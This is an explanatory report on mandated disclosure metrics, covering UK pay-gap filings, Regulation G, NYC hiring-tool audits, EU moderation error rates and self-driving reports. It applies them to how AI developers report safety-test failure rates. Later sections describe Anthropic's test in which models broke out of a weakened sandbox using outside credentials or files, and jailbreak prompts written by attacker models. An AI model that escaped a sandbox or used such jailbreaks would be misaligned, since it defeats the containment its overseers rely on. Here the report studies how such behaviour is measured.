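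Among employers that reported whole numbers for 2017, the curve predicted that 39 would report a gap of exactly zero, and 35 more than that did. When the researchers rounded every employer's gap to the nearest whole number, the curve predicted 201 at zero and the actual count was 64 higher, though this excess was less certain statistically. Overall, they estimate that between a third and a half of employers reporting no mean gap are probably misreporting.

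That share depends on which employers are counted as reporting zero. The 35 extra employers are 47% of the 74 that reported exactly zero, while the 64 extra employers are 24% of the 265 whose gaps round to zero. The range of a third to a half looks a little high for 2017 on the second method, although the excess was larger in later years. Zeros are a small part of the data in either case, and the extra ones came to between 0.3% and 0.6% of all employers that year.

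Reported gaps of exactly zero are the best evidence that some employers misreported on purpose, since ordinary mistakes rarely produce a perfect result. But some zeros may be placeholders, because the government website requires an entry in every box and a clerk without a figure might type 0.0.

Another piece of evidence for intent is weaker than Bailey and colleagues suggest. Between 28% and 36% of impossible filings showed the median woman ahead of the median man, compared with 13% to 15% of all filings with a non-zero median gap. The researchers argue that carelessness should have produced similar proportions, but the proportion depends on the type of error. Entering the quarters in reverse order, which Marriott lists as a common mistake, doesn't change the sign of the median gap, so about 15% of filings with that error would show women ahead. Entering the wrong sign usually turns a positive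 gap negative, so about 85% of filings with that error would show women ahead. If a quarter of the errors were wrong signs and the rest were reversed quarters, about a third of impossible filings would show women ahead even if no employer cheated. Bailey and colleagues do say that their inference rests on strong assumptions.

Marriott blames some of the errors on the official guidance at the time, which told employers to choose the hourly pay in the "middle of the range". If pay runs from £10 to £90 an hour, someone with no statistical training could easily take that to mean £50.

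### Who corrects an error

Employers can change their figures on the government website after filing. They have to give a reason, but the government doesn't publish it, and Bailey and colleagues failed to obtain the reasons through freedom of information requests. They found the changes by comparing old downloads of the data with newer ones. More than 5% of the 2017 filings had at least one changed figure, compared with 1.5% of the 2018 filings. Many employers made the correction on the same day they filed the next year's figures, which suggests that they found the error themselves, without outside pressure.

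Employers whose impossible figures showed men ahead were 3.3 percentage points more likely to refile than employers whose figures were possible. Those whose impossible figures showed women ahead were no more likely to refile. Some of the flattering errors might have been deliberate, or managers might recheck only the figures that make the employer look bad. Either way, the errors that stay in the public data tend to favour employers.

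The regulator did little to counteract this. In June 2021, the Equality and Human Rights Commission's website listed 51 enforcement actions, 50 of them for late filing. The other concerned an employer that had reported equal numbers of men and women in every pay quarter and also that its women earned nothing. The Commission said in 2018 that it had "mechanisms in place to identify questionable data", but they evidently led to few cases. Marriott suggested that same year that the government website should refuse impossible entries, but it still accepted impossible filings for 2020. An automatic check like this takes very little work, and an AI disclosure rule could include one from the start.

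The version of *Misreporting of Mandatory ESG Disclosures* published in *Management Science* gives a higher overall estimate of misreporting, at 12% to 15% of employers in 2017 and 8% to 11% in later years. Of roughly 10,500 employers, that is about 1,300 to 1,600 in 2017. The estimate covers all misreporting, so it doesn't contradict the finding that 4.8% of filings were impossible. Its trend is more hopeful, though, because the rate of impossible filings showed no such improvement.

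The two versions also differ on whether outside audits help. In the working paper, employers that paid for an audit of their social responsibility reporting had fewer impossible filings but no fewer perfect zeros. One possible explanation is that these auditors catch arithmetic errors but miss invented figures. In the published version, employers with an ESG audit, or with a financial audit from one of the four biggest accounting firms, were less likely to misreport overall. Employers whose pay-gap reports had been the subject of a news article were also less likely to misreport. These findings don't prove that the audits or articles made reports more accurate, since careful employers may be more likely to buy audits.

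### Narratives, reasons and action plans

British employers can link their filing to a page that explains it. Bailey and colleagues found that employers that do this misreport less on every measure they used. Writing an explanation may help an employer notice a mistake, or may make inconsistencies easier for others to see. But employers that care about the subject are also more likely to both write a page and calculate their figures correctly, so requiring every employer to write one might reduce misreporting less than the comparison implies.

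Few employers publish their pay gap voluntarily. Blundell and colleagues cite a survey of 855 private and non-profit employers, carried out before the Regulations, in which only a third had ever calculated their pay gap and 3% had made it public. When the government suspended the reporting duty during the pandemic, the number of filings for 2019 fell by nearly 40%. Employers with more women were more likely to file, although the average reported gap was no smaller. An average of voluntary figures describes only the employers that chose to publish, just as the safety results in today's system cards describe only the AI developers that chose to publish them.

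Ireland requires employers to publish what they believe are the reasons for their pay gaps, and the measures they are taking or proposing in response. This helps readers distinguish an airline whose pilots are mostly men from an employer that pays women less for the same work. But because employers only have to give their opinion, they can offer a convenient reason that a regulator could not prove false.

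Britain is moving towards requiring employers to publish action plans rather than explain their pay gaps. Employers can already publish a plan voluntarily alongside their figures. The UK Government's *What Employer Action Plans Mean for You* gives spring 2027 as the date for mandatory plans, subject to secondary legislation. Mondaq's *Equality Action Plans* explains that an employer picks at least two actions from a government list of 18, one to address the pay gap and one to support employees going through menopause. The employer also writes 200 words on the overall plan and 100 words on each action, explaining why it chose the action and how it will track progress. Under the current scheme, a senior person confirms that the information is accurate. Mondaq expects enforcement to rely mostly on naming employers that don't comply.

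An action plan gives readers a record to compare with later pay gaps, though it doesn't affect the figures or show that the chosen actions will work. If an employer promised to consider all eligible staff for promotion automatically, and its top pay quarter was still 80% men three years later, readers could ask why.

The European Union's Pay Transparency Directive goes further. Law360's *Firms Tackle EU Pay Transparency Law Ahead Of UK Reforms* reports that law firms may have given preparations for the British changes lower priority because of it. The Directive, adopted in 2023, gave member states until June 7, 2026 to write its requirements into national law. The first reports are due in June 2027 from employers with at least 150 workers, and in 2031 from those with 100 to 149. The required figures resemble Britain's, but also include the pay gap for each category of workers doing the same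 work or work of equal value.

An Irish employer only has to state the reasons for its pay gap. Under the Directive, an employer must carry out a pay assessment with workers' representatives if average pay differs between men and women by at least 5% in any category and the employer neither justifies the difference by objective, gender-neutral criteria nor corrects it within six months of reporting.

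Close the Gap's *Response to the UK Government consultation on equal pay and pay discrimination* (2026) argues that pay-gap reporting has made pay discrimination less visible. The Scottish campaign group says employers and the public now discuss the gap in average pay, which can be wide or narrow whether or not an employer illegally pays a woman less than a man for equal work. This is one organisation's judgment, but any prescribed metric, including a single failure rate for an AI model, can draw attention away from what it doesn't measure.

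### Reconciliation under Regulation G

American securities law handles supplementary figures more tidily. Listed companies have to calculate profit by standard accounting rules, but many also publish an "adjusted" profit that leaves out costs they regard as unusual. The Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation G, in force since 2003, allows this if the company also presents the most directly comparable standard measure and a *reconciliation*, a schedule showing how to get from one to the other. The adjusted measure, taken together with what accompanies it, must not mislead.

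Suppose a company made a loss of $40 million under standard accounting rules and wants to announce an adjusted profit of $25 million. It would have to show that it added back $50 million in restructuring costs and $15 million in share-based pay. An investor who considers share-based pay an ordinary cost can subtract the $15 million and get an adjusted profit of $10 million. A separate rule for formal filings requires the company to give the standard figure at least equal prominence, so it can't put the loss in a footnote.

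British law firms that added their partners in 2018 faced no such requirement. Here is what a reconciliation might contain for an imaginary firm:

| | Men | Men's mean hourly pay | Women | Women's mean hourly pay | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees (the statutory figure) | 400 | £40.00 | 600 | £32.00 | 20.0% |
| Partners | 160 | £240.00 | 40 | £200.00 | 16.7% |
| Everyone | 560 | £97.14 | 640 | £42.50 | 56.3% |

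The gap is 20% among employees and 16.7% among partners, but 56% for the firm as a whole, because partners earn several times as much as employees and four in five partners are men. Without a reconciliation, the firm could publish the 16.7% as its supplementary figure and give the impression that including partners would improve its result. Readers can calculate the firm-wide gap themselves if they have the number of men and women in each group and their average pay.

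The law firm's table has to include more information than the profit schedule, because percentages don't add up line by line as profit adjustments do. A reconciliation between two rates has to include the counts behind them. In the earlier AI example, a reader could get from 3% of attempts to 20% of tasks only by knowing how many tasks failed.

Regulation G doesn't make adjusted figures comparable between companies, because each company still chooses its own adjustments. It also depends on there being a standard figure to reconcile them to. American companies have one for profit and British employers have one for pay, but AI developers in California have none for safety. A prescribed metric would be useful even to readers who think it measures the wrong thing, because it would give developers a common figure to reconcile their own to.

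### Whether disclosure changed pay

Blundell and colleagues' paper merges the two British studies that the government cited in its review of the Regulations. It uses an official survey covering 1% of employees, so misreporting by employers doesn't affect its results.

Their sample was people working for firms that had 200 to 300 employees in 2015, before the government began consulting on the rule. They compared how pay changed from 2018 onwards at firms above and below the 250-employee threshold, and then compared the change for women with the change for men. Because they used each firm's size in 2015, a firm couldn't change groups by growing or shrinking later.

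Before the rule, women at the larger firms earned £2.58 an hour less than men, a gap of 16%. The rule narrowed the gap by about 3 percentage points, or 19% of its original size, almost entirely through men's pay. Men's pay ended up 2.9% lower than it would have been otherwise, while women's pay showed no detectable change. Men at these firms earned about £16 an hour on average, so 2.9% is roughly 47p, which is nearly all of the narrowing. Their pay grew more slowly rather than being cut, apparently because extra payments such as bonuses grew less and, in 2019 at least, because fewer men won promotions.

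Those results come from tracking the same people at the same employers. When the researchers also allowed for people joining and leaving, the effect on the gap shrank and was no longer statistically significant. An employer's published gap covers whoever works there on the snapshot date, so the weaker result is arguably closer to what its filings would show. The published figures have barely changed. The average mean gap was about 14% in the first year and 13% in 2022–23, and the average median gap stayed between 12% and 13%.

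As the government's review warned, the effect may not extend to much bigger employers. Bailey and colleagues cite a study by Raghunandan and Rajgopal that found a modest narrowing at small employers and no effect at those with more than 500 staff. A disclosure rule for frontier AI would cover a handful of very large companies, which is a reason for caution in applying the 19% figure to them.

Austria's 2011 law requires employers above a size threshold to produce pay reports for internal use. Gulyas, Seitz and Sinha (2021) tracked wages before and after the law and found no discernible effect on men's pay, women's pay or the gap. Their estimates were precise enough to rule out a narrowing of more than 0.4 percentage points.

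Austrian employers may have felt less pressure because the public never saw the reports, an explanation that Blundell and colleagues attribute to Gulyas and colleagues. This can't be the full explanation, because Denmark's rule also gives pay information to employees and not to the public, and a study there found that it slowed men's wage growth and compressed pay. A study of Canadian universities, where anyone can look up salaries above a certain level, found the same pattern as in Britain and Denmark.

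The British evidence on public pressure is also mixed. In two YouGov surveys, firms with wider gaps had worse reputations among women and among employees generally. Firms that spent more on advertising before the rule, and so presumably had more to lose from bad publicity, seem to have narrowed their gaps more. Blundell and colleagues describe this evidence as suggestive and don't claim it shows cause. But *The Impact of Mandated Pay Gap Transparency on Firms' Reputations as Employers* (Sharkey, Pontikes and Hsu, 2022) found little evidence that employees reacted badly when their own firms disclosed large gaps.

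Whether slower pay growth for men counts as success depends on what the rule was meant to achieve. The prescribed figure is a ratio, so the same improvement can come from women's pay rising or men's pay stalling. The published percentages don't show which happened, and it took a separate survey to find out. If employers had also had to publish men's and women's average pay, as some other countries require, readers could have seen which average was changing at each employer.

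## Laws that already prescribe calculations for automated systems

British pay-gap law applies a formula to an employer's payroll, and New York City applies one to hiring software. The European Union requires online platforms to report the error rate of their automated moderation, and American regulators collect figures on self-driving cars. New York's rule is the closest of these to a prescribed metric because it specifies both the numerator and the denominator.

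### Hiring tools in New York City

Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. It bars an employer from using an "automated employment decision tool", such as software that ranks CVs, unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results online. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculation. For a tool that selects people, it has two steps:

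selection rate = people in a category who move forward ÷ people in that category who applied

impact ratio = selection rate of the category ÷ selection rate of the most selected category

The auditor does this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for every combination of the two. The law sets no pass mark, but readers tend to apply the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in American employment law that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign that a hiring practice may be discriminatory.

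These rows come from the city's own worked example:

| Category | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,390 | 667 | 48.0% | 1.000 |
| Women | 1,181 | 555 | 47.0% | 0.979 |
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

The tool selects men and women at almost the same rate, and the only ratio below 0.8 belongs to a group of 17 people. If the tool had selected one more person from that group, the ratio would have been 0.902.

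The rule therefore lets the auditor leave out the impact ratio of any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. Leaving out the 17 women would raise the lowest ratio in the example to 0.806, just above the four-fifths line. But the auditor must justify the exclusion, and the summary must still give the group's size and selection rate. The law firm Paul Hastings points out that readers can calculate the missing ratio from these figures.

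A minimum number of people would have handled the statistical problem of small groups better than a percentage. In this example, the auditor could exclude all 41 Native American applicants because they are 1.6% of the total. In the city's second example, which has only 168 applicants, a category of four people is 2.4% of the data and must be included.

The official example also contains a mistake. Its table by race lists 408 Hispanic applicants, 204 of them selected, but its table by race and sex lists 395, with 172 selected. Thirteen extra applicants can't account for 32 extra selections. The second set of counts would give a Hispanic impact ratio of about 0.84 instead of the printed 0.97. The tables agree in every other row, so this is probably a slip. An automatic check of the totals would have caught it, as well as the impossible pay-gap filings in Britain.

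### Applicants the audit can't classify

Many applicants don't state their sex or race. The auditor leaves them out of the ratios, and the summary must include the number left out, which is 250 in the city's example.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, show how much difference such people could make. They suppose that every unclassified applicant belonged to one group, and calculate that group's selection rate twice, first as if the tool had rejected all of them and then as if it had selected all of them:

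lowest rate = selected ÷ (applicants + unknown)

highest rate = (selected + unknown) ÷ (applicants + unknown)

In the city's example, 170 of 390 Black applicants are selected, which gives an impact ratio of 0.84. Adding the 250 unknowns to this group gives a selection rate between 26.6% and 65.6%, depending on how many of the unknowns were selected. If the rate for White applicants, the most selected group, stays the same, the impact ratio could be between 0.51 and 1.27.

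That is a worst case, since all 250 are unlikely to belong to one group. On the same assumption, 70% of the impact ratios in real audits that gave the number of unknowns could have been below 0.8. If the unknowns instead had the same mix of sex and race as everyone else, the share would fall to 28%. This information was missing for some applicants in 83% of the audits, and several audits were missing it for far more people than they counted.

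### Scores, borrowed data and invented data

Some tools give each applicant a score, and the employer decides what score is high enough. For these tools, the rule replaces the selection rate with a "scoring rate", the share of people in a category who score above the median for the whole sample. Using the median makes the calculation uniform, but few employers with hundreds of applicants interview the top half.

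Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The prescribed impact ratio is 1.00, indicating parity. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, the selection rate is 16% for men and 4% for women, a ratio of 0.25. The prescribed figure would be accurate but would give very little information about who got an interview.

An audit normally has to use "historical data", meaning records of the tool's real use. The records can come from several employers, but an employer that has used the tool before may rely on the pooled result only if it contributed its own data. The rule sets no minimum contribution. For example, a tool might advance 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women at one employer, and 50 of 100 men and 10 of 100 women at a smaller one. The smaller employer's own ratio is 0.20, but the pooled ratio is 0.92, and both employers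 could post the pooled figure.

Gerchick and colleagues found signs of such sharing. Audit reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, all on tools from the vendor HireVue, seemed to include results from the same analyses. The reports didn't make this clear, and readers usually couldn't tell how much of an employer's own data an audit contained.

The auditor may use test data if there isn't enough historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, but the rule sets no numerical threshold for that phrase. The summary must explain why test data was used and where it came from. About 16% of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected used test data. In some cases the auditor had produced applicants' scores with a random number generator, which gives every large group a ratio close to 1, whatever the real tool does.

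### Who decides whether the law applies

The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. An employer that bases 60% of its decision on the tool's score therefore needs an audit, while one that uses the same software but counts the score for 40% and an interview for 60% may not. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, employers can properly consider themselves outside the law as long as human managers play the predominant role.

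Outsiders cannot see those weights, a problem Wright and colleagues (2024) encountered in *Null Compliance*. In the autumn of 2023, they had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes per employer, as a determined job seeker might. After checking the students' findings, the researchers counted 18 employers with an audit report and 13 with the notice that tells applicants about the tool.

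| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Had none open at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Nobody knows how many employers use a tool that the law covers, so the rate of violations can't be calculated. The 391 employers are only the ones the students looked at, and it doesn't follow that 95% of them broke the law. An employer with no audit online might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or might be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can count only the employers that comply. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' follow-up emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

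The rules also don't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone, the whole hiring process, or some part of that process, as Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. A tool might pass men and women at equal rates to a manager who then rejects most of the women, or a manager might correct for a biased tool.

### What the published audits contain

In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine of 386 impact ratios (about 2%) were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of 116 audits published up to November 2024.

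Much of that contrast could come from the denominator. A full audit has 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and 14 for the combinations. Three of these are always 1.00, because the most selected group in each set is compared with itself. If each of the other 20 independently had a 3% chance of falling below 0.8, about 46% of audits would contain at least one such ratio. Real ratios aren't independent, and the two samples differ, so this doesn't fully reconcile the studies. But an employer could describe the same set of audits by the 97% of ratios that are at least 0.8, and a critic by the nearly half of audits that contain a lower one.

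Employers may also be more likely to publish audits with favorable results. Wright and colleagues cite interviews in which auditors said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8 for some group, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had removed a report with ratios below 0.8 before the study began, and the researchers couldn't establish why.

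Such employers may have been acting rationally, since publishing can carry more legal risk than staying silent, and that weakens a duty to publish. The penalty for breaking Local Law 144 is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, which Wright and colleagues put at a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more. The city doesn't require an employer to act on a low ratio, but an applicant's lawyer can use it. That risk has probably grown since December 2025, when New York State amended its human rights law to recognise expressly that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, whatever the employer intended (National Law Review, *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*).

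Even the formula left room for interpretation. An impact ratio can't exceed 1 under the city's definition, because the denominator is the highest rate. Yet 54% of the audits had a ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. An auditor might decide that a group was too small to be the comparison but still publish its ratio.

Other gaps make it hard to follow a tool over time. Gerchick and colleagues couldn't find the date of first use in 86% of the audits, although the rule requires it. They also couldn't find the type of job in 62%, but the rule doesn't require that. Some employers or auditors posted each new audit at the same web address, which erased the previous one. The researchers recommend that future laws require a public repository, permanent copies, a machine-readable format and a version number for the tool.

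### The Comptroller's audit

The New York State Comptroller audited how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies' audits and found at least 17 potential problems. They also called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.

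Neither count can serve as a violation rate for New York. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, explain that the 32 companies came from lists of employers that had *published* audits, compiled by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. The review left out employers that had posted nothing. The 17 are also potential breaches of particular requirements, so they don't show that 17 companies broke the law. (Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting Group, which carries out these audits for a living.)

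The city accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking and more use of its own technical experts. It refused to research why it received so few complaints, or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. It said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it was unlikely to see much because its complaint line sent most test callers elsewhere.

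The department has since gained money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new research and analytics division and a commissioner who has made algorithmic decisions one of his early priorities. Better enforcement could produce more audits with fewer errors, but the formula would still use the median score even where it differs from an employer's real cut-off.

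### Content moderation in the European Union

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires most online platforms to report on their content moderation at least once a year. If they use automated tools, the report must include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report twice a year and break the accuracy indicators down by language.

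At first, each platform chose the layout of its own reports. In November 2024 the European Commission adopted standard templates, with common reporting periods and content categories. Platforms had to start collecting data to fit the templates from July 2025, for the first standardized reports in early 2026. The templates make it much easier to compare two platforms' counts of removed posts.

An error rate is harder to standardise, and the Act itself doesn't define one. Suppose a platform has a million posts, of which 10,000 break its rules. Its filter removes 5,000 posts, 4,500 of them correctly, so it wrongly removes 500 and misses 5,500.

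| What the platform divides | Error rate |
|---|---|
| All mistakes by all posts | 0.6% |
| Wrong removals by all removals | 10% |
| Missed posts by all rule-breaking posts | 55% |

The first figure looks excellent because nearly all posts are harmless. A filter that removed nothing would score 1% on it. The second figure matters most to someone worried about censorship, and the third to someone worried about abuse.

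The numerator is also hard to calculate, because someone has to decide which removals were wrong. A platform could count the removals it reversed on appeal, which is easy, but many users never appeal, and nobody appeals about an abusive post that the filter missed. It could instead have staff check a random sample of posts. This would catch both kinds of mistake, but the result would depend on how strictly the staff apply the rules. A reader can compare two platforms' error rates only if both used the same method and the same denominator. Even then, the platform with more borderline posts would probably have the higher rate.

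### Self-driving cars

Miles driven are an obvious denominator for self-driving cars. California has required companies that test such cars on its roads to report each year how many miles they drove in autonomous mode and how many times the system "disengaged". The system disengages when the technology fails or when safety requires the test driver to take over. Journalists and companies divided one number by the other and ranked the results.

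The ranking misled people because neither miles nor disengagements meant the same thing at every company. If one company drives 100,000 miles on quiet suburban roads with ten disengagements, and another drives 100,000 miles in the middle of San Francisco with 100, the first has 10,000 miles per disengagement and the second has 1,000. But the second car might well be better on any given street. A company could also improve its figure by moving its tests somewhere easier.

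The count of disengagements also depends on the driver's judgment and on which takeovers the company considers necessary for safety. A company that tells its drivers to take over at the first sign of trouble will report more disengagements than one whose drivers wait. This gives companies an incentive to have drivers wait, even though waiting is more dangerous. In 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed replacing disengagement reports with reports on more specific events, such as particular system failures.

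The federal government counts crashes, which are harder to dispute than disengagements. Since 2021, a standing order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems or advanced driver assistance. But the order doesn't collect the total miles each fleet drives, so a crash rate can't be calculated from its data alone. Readers have to get the mileage elsewhere, often from the company. The agency also narrowed the set of reportable crashes in June 2025, so a fall in the count after that date could be partly due to the rule change.

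### What carries over to general-purpose AI

The part of New York's rule most useful for AI safety tests is the requirement to publish the counts behind each ratio, including the number of people left out. The same bounds can be calculated when a developer discards test attempts. If the developer with 30 failures in 1,000 attempts had also discarded 100 attempts, for example because the software crashed, its failure rate over all 1,100 would be between 2.7% and 11.8%. Readers can calculate this range only if the developer publishes the number of discarded attempts.

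An AI rule could also copy the duty to explain any use of test data, and add the repository and version numbers that New York lacks. It would need to specify whether a figure describes the model alone or the model with its safeguards. Cen and Alur raise the same question about hiring tools and managers. The rule should also define who must report by facts that a regulator can check. California's thresholds for frontier developers, which are based on training compute and revenue, are easier to check than how heavily a manager relies on a score.

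The denominators are harder to transfer to AI tests. Applicants exist whether or not anyone audits the tool, and the employer can count them from its records. A developer writes its own test cases, so it decides how many easy ones to include and where one case ends and the next begins. If a model has to break into a simulated network in ten stages and exceeds its permissions at one of them, the developer could record one failure in one task or one failure in ten tasks. New York didn't have to define an applicant in much detail, but a rule for AI tests would have to define a task before it could require developers to divide by the number of tasks.

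Using the same unit isn't enough to make figures comparable. The companies all measured distance in miles, but the comparison still failed because the roads were different. Similarly, two AI developers could agree on exactly what counts as an attempt and still publish failure rates that can't be compared, if one tested its model on harder requests.

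## Choosing the population a safety test covers

Before running a safety test, a developer has to decide what the figure should describe, find or write the test cases, choose how many of each kind to include, and set up the model.

### What the figure should describe

A failure rate could describe how often ordinary users get an unsafe answer, how easily an attacker can get one, or how often the model breaks a rule by itself while working on a hard task. A test of 1,000 requests picked at random from everyday use would be a good guide to what ordinary users experience, but it would reveal almost nothing about attackers, because few or none of the requests would come from them.

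Anthropic has a test for rule-breaking on hard tasks. It uses a sandbox, a closed environment that is supposed to keep a model away from everything else on a computer or network. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and that a model could solve most of them only by escaping. Anthropic counted the scenarios in which a model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox:

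| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Mythos 5 can be expected to break out in fewer than 39% of a programmer's tasks, because a model can finish most real tasks without breaking any rules. To predict incidents, a reader would also need to know how often real work puts the model in the same position as the test did. If that happened in one task in 1,000, and the model behaved as it did in the test, it would break out in 39 of every 100,000 tasks.

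The hard scenarios work well for comparing the five models, though. On ordinary tasks, all five might have scored close to zero, which would have hidden the drop from 39% to 3.1%. It is a mistake to cite a test as support for a claim it doesn't cover, as when a developer uses its results on everyday requests as evidence that criminals can't misuse the model.

### Where the cases come from

Cases from ordinary traffic come closest to real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation using more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, the company's coding agent. Astra, the flagship model OpenAI released in September, received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

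That population represents the work of OpenAI's own staff, who presumably ask for different things than a hospital or a teenager would. A sample of ordinary traffic can also easily miss rare failures. If a serious failure happened once in 100,000 tasks, a sample of 54,000 would have a 58% chance of containing none.

For harmful requests, OpenAI uses a harder test set, which it calls Production Benchmarks, because its older tests had become so easy that they no longer separated good models from better ones. It describes the new set as "conversations representative of challenging examples from production data", meaning data from real use of its products. OpenAI built the set around cases in which its existing models weren't yet giving ideal responses.

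Many benchmarks (standard sets of test cases) are saturated, meaning that the best models' scores are now too close together to tell the models apart. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, of which 29 showed high or very high saturation.

OpenAI warns that error rates on the Production Benchmarks are "not representative of average production traffic". A reader who took them as the share of ChatGPT conversations that go wrong would greatly overestimate that share.

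Choosing cases that earlier models got wrong can also distort a comparison between models. Imagine that an old and a new model each fail on 500 of the same 10,000 conversations, with 200 failures in common. The models are equally safe, but if the developer builds its test from the old model's 500 failures, the old model fails 100% of the test and the new one 40%. A test built from the new model's failures would give the opposite result. In practice a model's answers vary from one run to the next, so the contrast would be less extreme, but the test would still favor whichever model the developer hadn't used to pick the cases.

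OpenAI acknowledges this effect in its test of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's training to refuse. Other AI models, told to attack GPT models, wrote the prompts. OpenAI says it expected GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to refuse less often than Astra, because the prompts were designed to jailbreak earlier models. Astra's lead in that test comes partly from how OpenAI chose the prompts, though Astra also did better against different attackers that adapted to its answers.

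Written attacks are the best way to measure resistance to a determined opponent, but if a developer trains its model on the same attacks, the result will overstate the model's resistance. OpenAI wrote half the jailbreak prompts in its test with an attacker model that it hadn't used to create training data. If a model does much worse on those prompts than on the rest, it has probably learned to recognise a style of attack more than to refuse dangerous help. A rule could require developers to report results for familiar and unfamiliar attacks separately.

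A test of harmful requests also needs harmless ones, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. OpenAI and Anthropic both test for refusals of harmless requests. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports a high rate of safe responses to harmful requests and one of the lowest rates of refusing harmless requests among recent models. The refusal rate shows something the main score leaves out, as the share of men and women who received a bonus does in British pay-gap reports.

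### Easy and hard cases

Suppose two developers have models that each fail on 1% of easy cases and 20% of hard ones. One developer makes its test 90% easy and 10% hard, and the other uses equal numbers of each:

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%

0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 20% = 10.5%

The developer that tests on more hard cases reports a failure rate 3.6 times as high as its rival's, even though the two models behave identically. If it halved its failure rates on both kinds of case, to 0.5% and 10%, it would report 5.25% and still look worse than its rival. A disclosure rule that did not specify the mix of cases would therefore penalise developers for testing strictly.

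A test with mostly easy cases is closer to ordinary use, but it may contain too few hard cases to measure how often the system fails on them. If 1% of traffic is hard and a developer tests 1,000 randomly chosen cases, about ten will be hard. If the system's true failure rate on hard cases is 20%, there is roughly a one in ten chance that the developer will see no failures among them.

Fortunately, the developer doesn't have to test cases in the same proportions as it reports them. It can test 500 easy and 500 hard cases, calculate a failure rate for each group, and then weight the two rates by their shares of real traffic:

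0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 20% = 1.19%

Pollsters do much the same when they interview extra people from a small group and then reduce that group's weight in the total. The disadvantage is that the rate for easy cases now comes from 500 cases instead of about 990. If the developer also publishes the two rates, a reader who cares about attackers can give the hard cases more weight.

Comparing models' failure rates on hard cases requires an agreed definition of a hard case. If each developer calls a case hard when its own model struggles with it, two models' 20% failure rates are measured on different requests. A rule could instead define difficulty by something an outsider could check, such as whether the user hides the purpose of the request, or by how often a fixed group of older models failed on the case.

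Changes in the mix of easy and hard cases are easiest to spot by comparing releases. If a developer's overall failure rate falls while the rates for easy and hard cases both stay the same, only the proportions of those cases have changed.

### Exclusions and languages

Leaving cases out changes the population after the developer has chosen it. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a recent example from Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 percentage points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, but Fable's covered 113 because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks that had used a fallback model. Fable's safety filters hand certain blocked requests to another Claude model, which may be what happened in those nine tasks.

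The nine missing tasks could considerably affect the gap between Fable and Astra. If Fable averaged 50% on its 113 tasks, its score on all 122 would range from 46.3% with no credit for the other nine to 53.7% with full credit. Astra would still be ahead, by between 1.8 and 9.2 points.

Excluding requests that filters divert to another model could reverse a reader's impression of a safety test's results. For example, a test might include 100 dangerous requests, 90 of which the filters divert to another model that refuses them all. The original model answers the other ten, five of them unsafely. The failure rate is then 5% of all the dangerous requests but 50% of those that got past the filters. Both figures are useful, and a reader who knows that the filters diverted 90 requests can convert one into the other.

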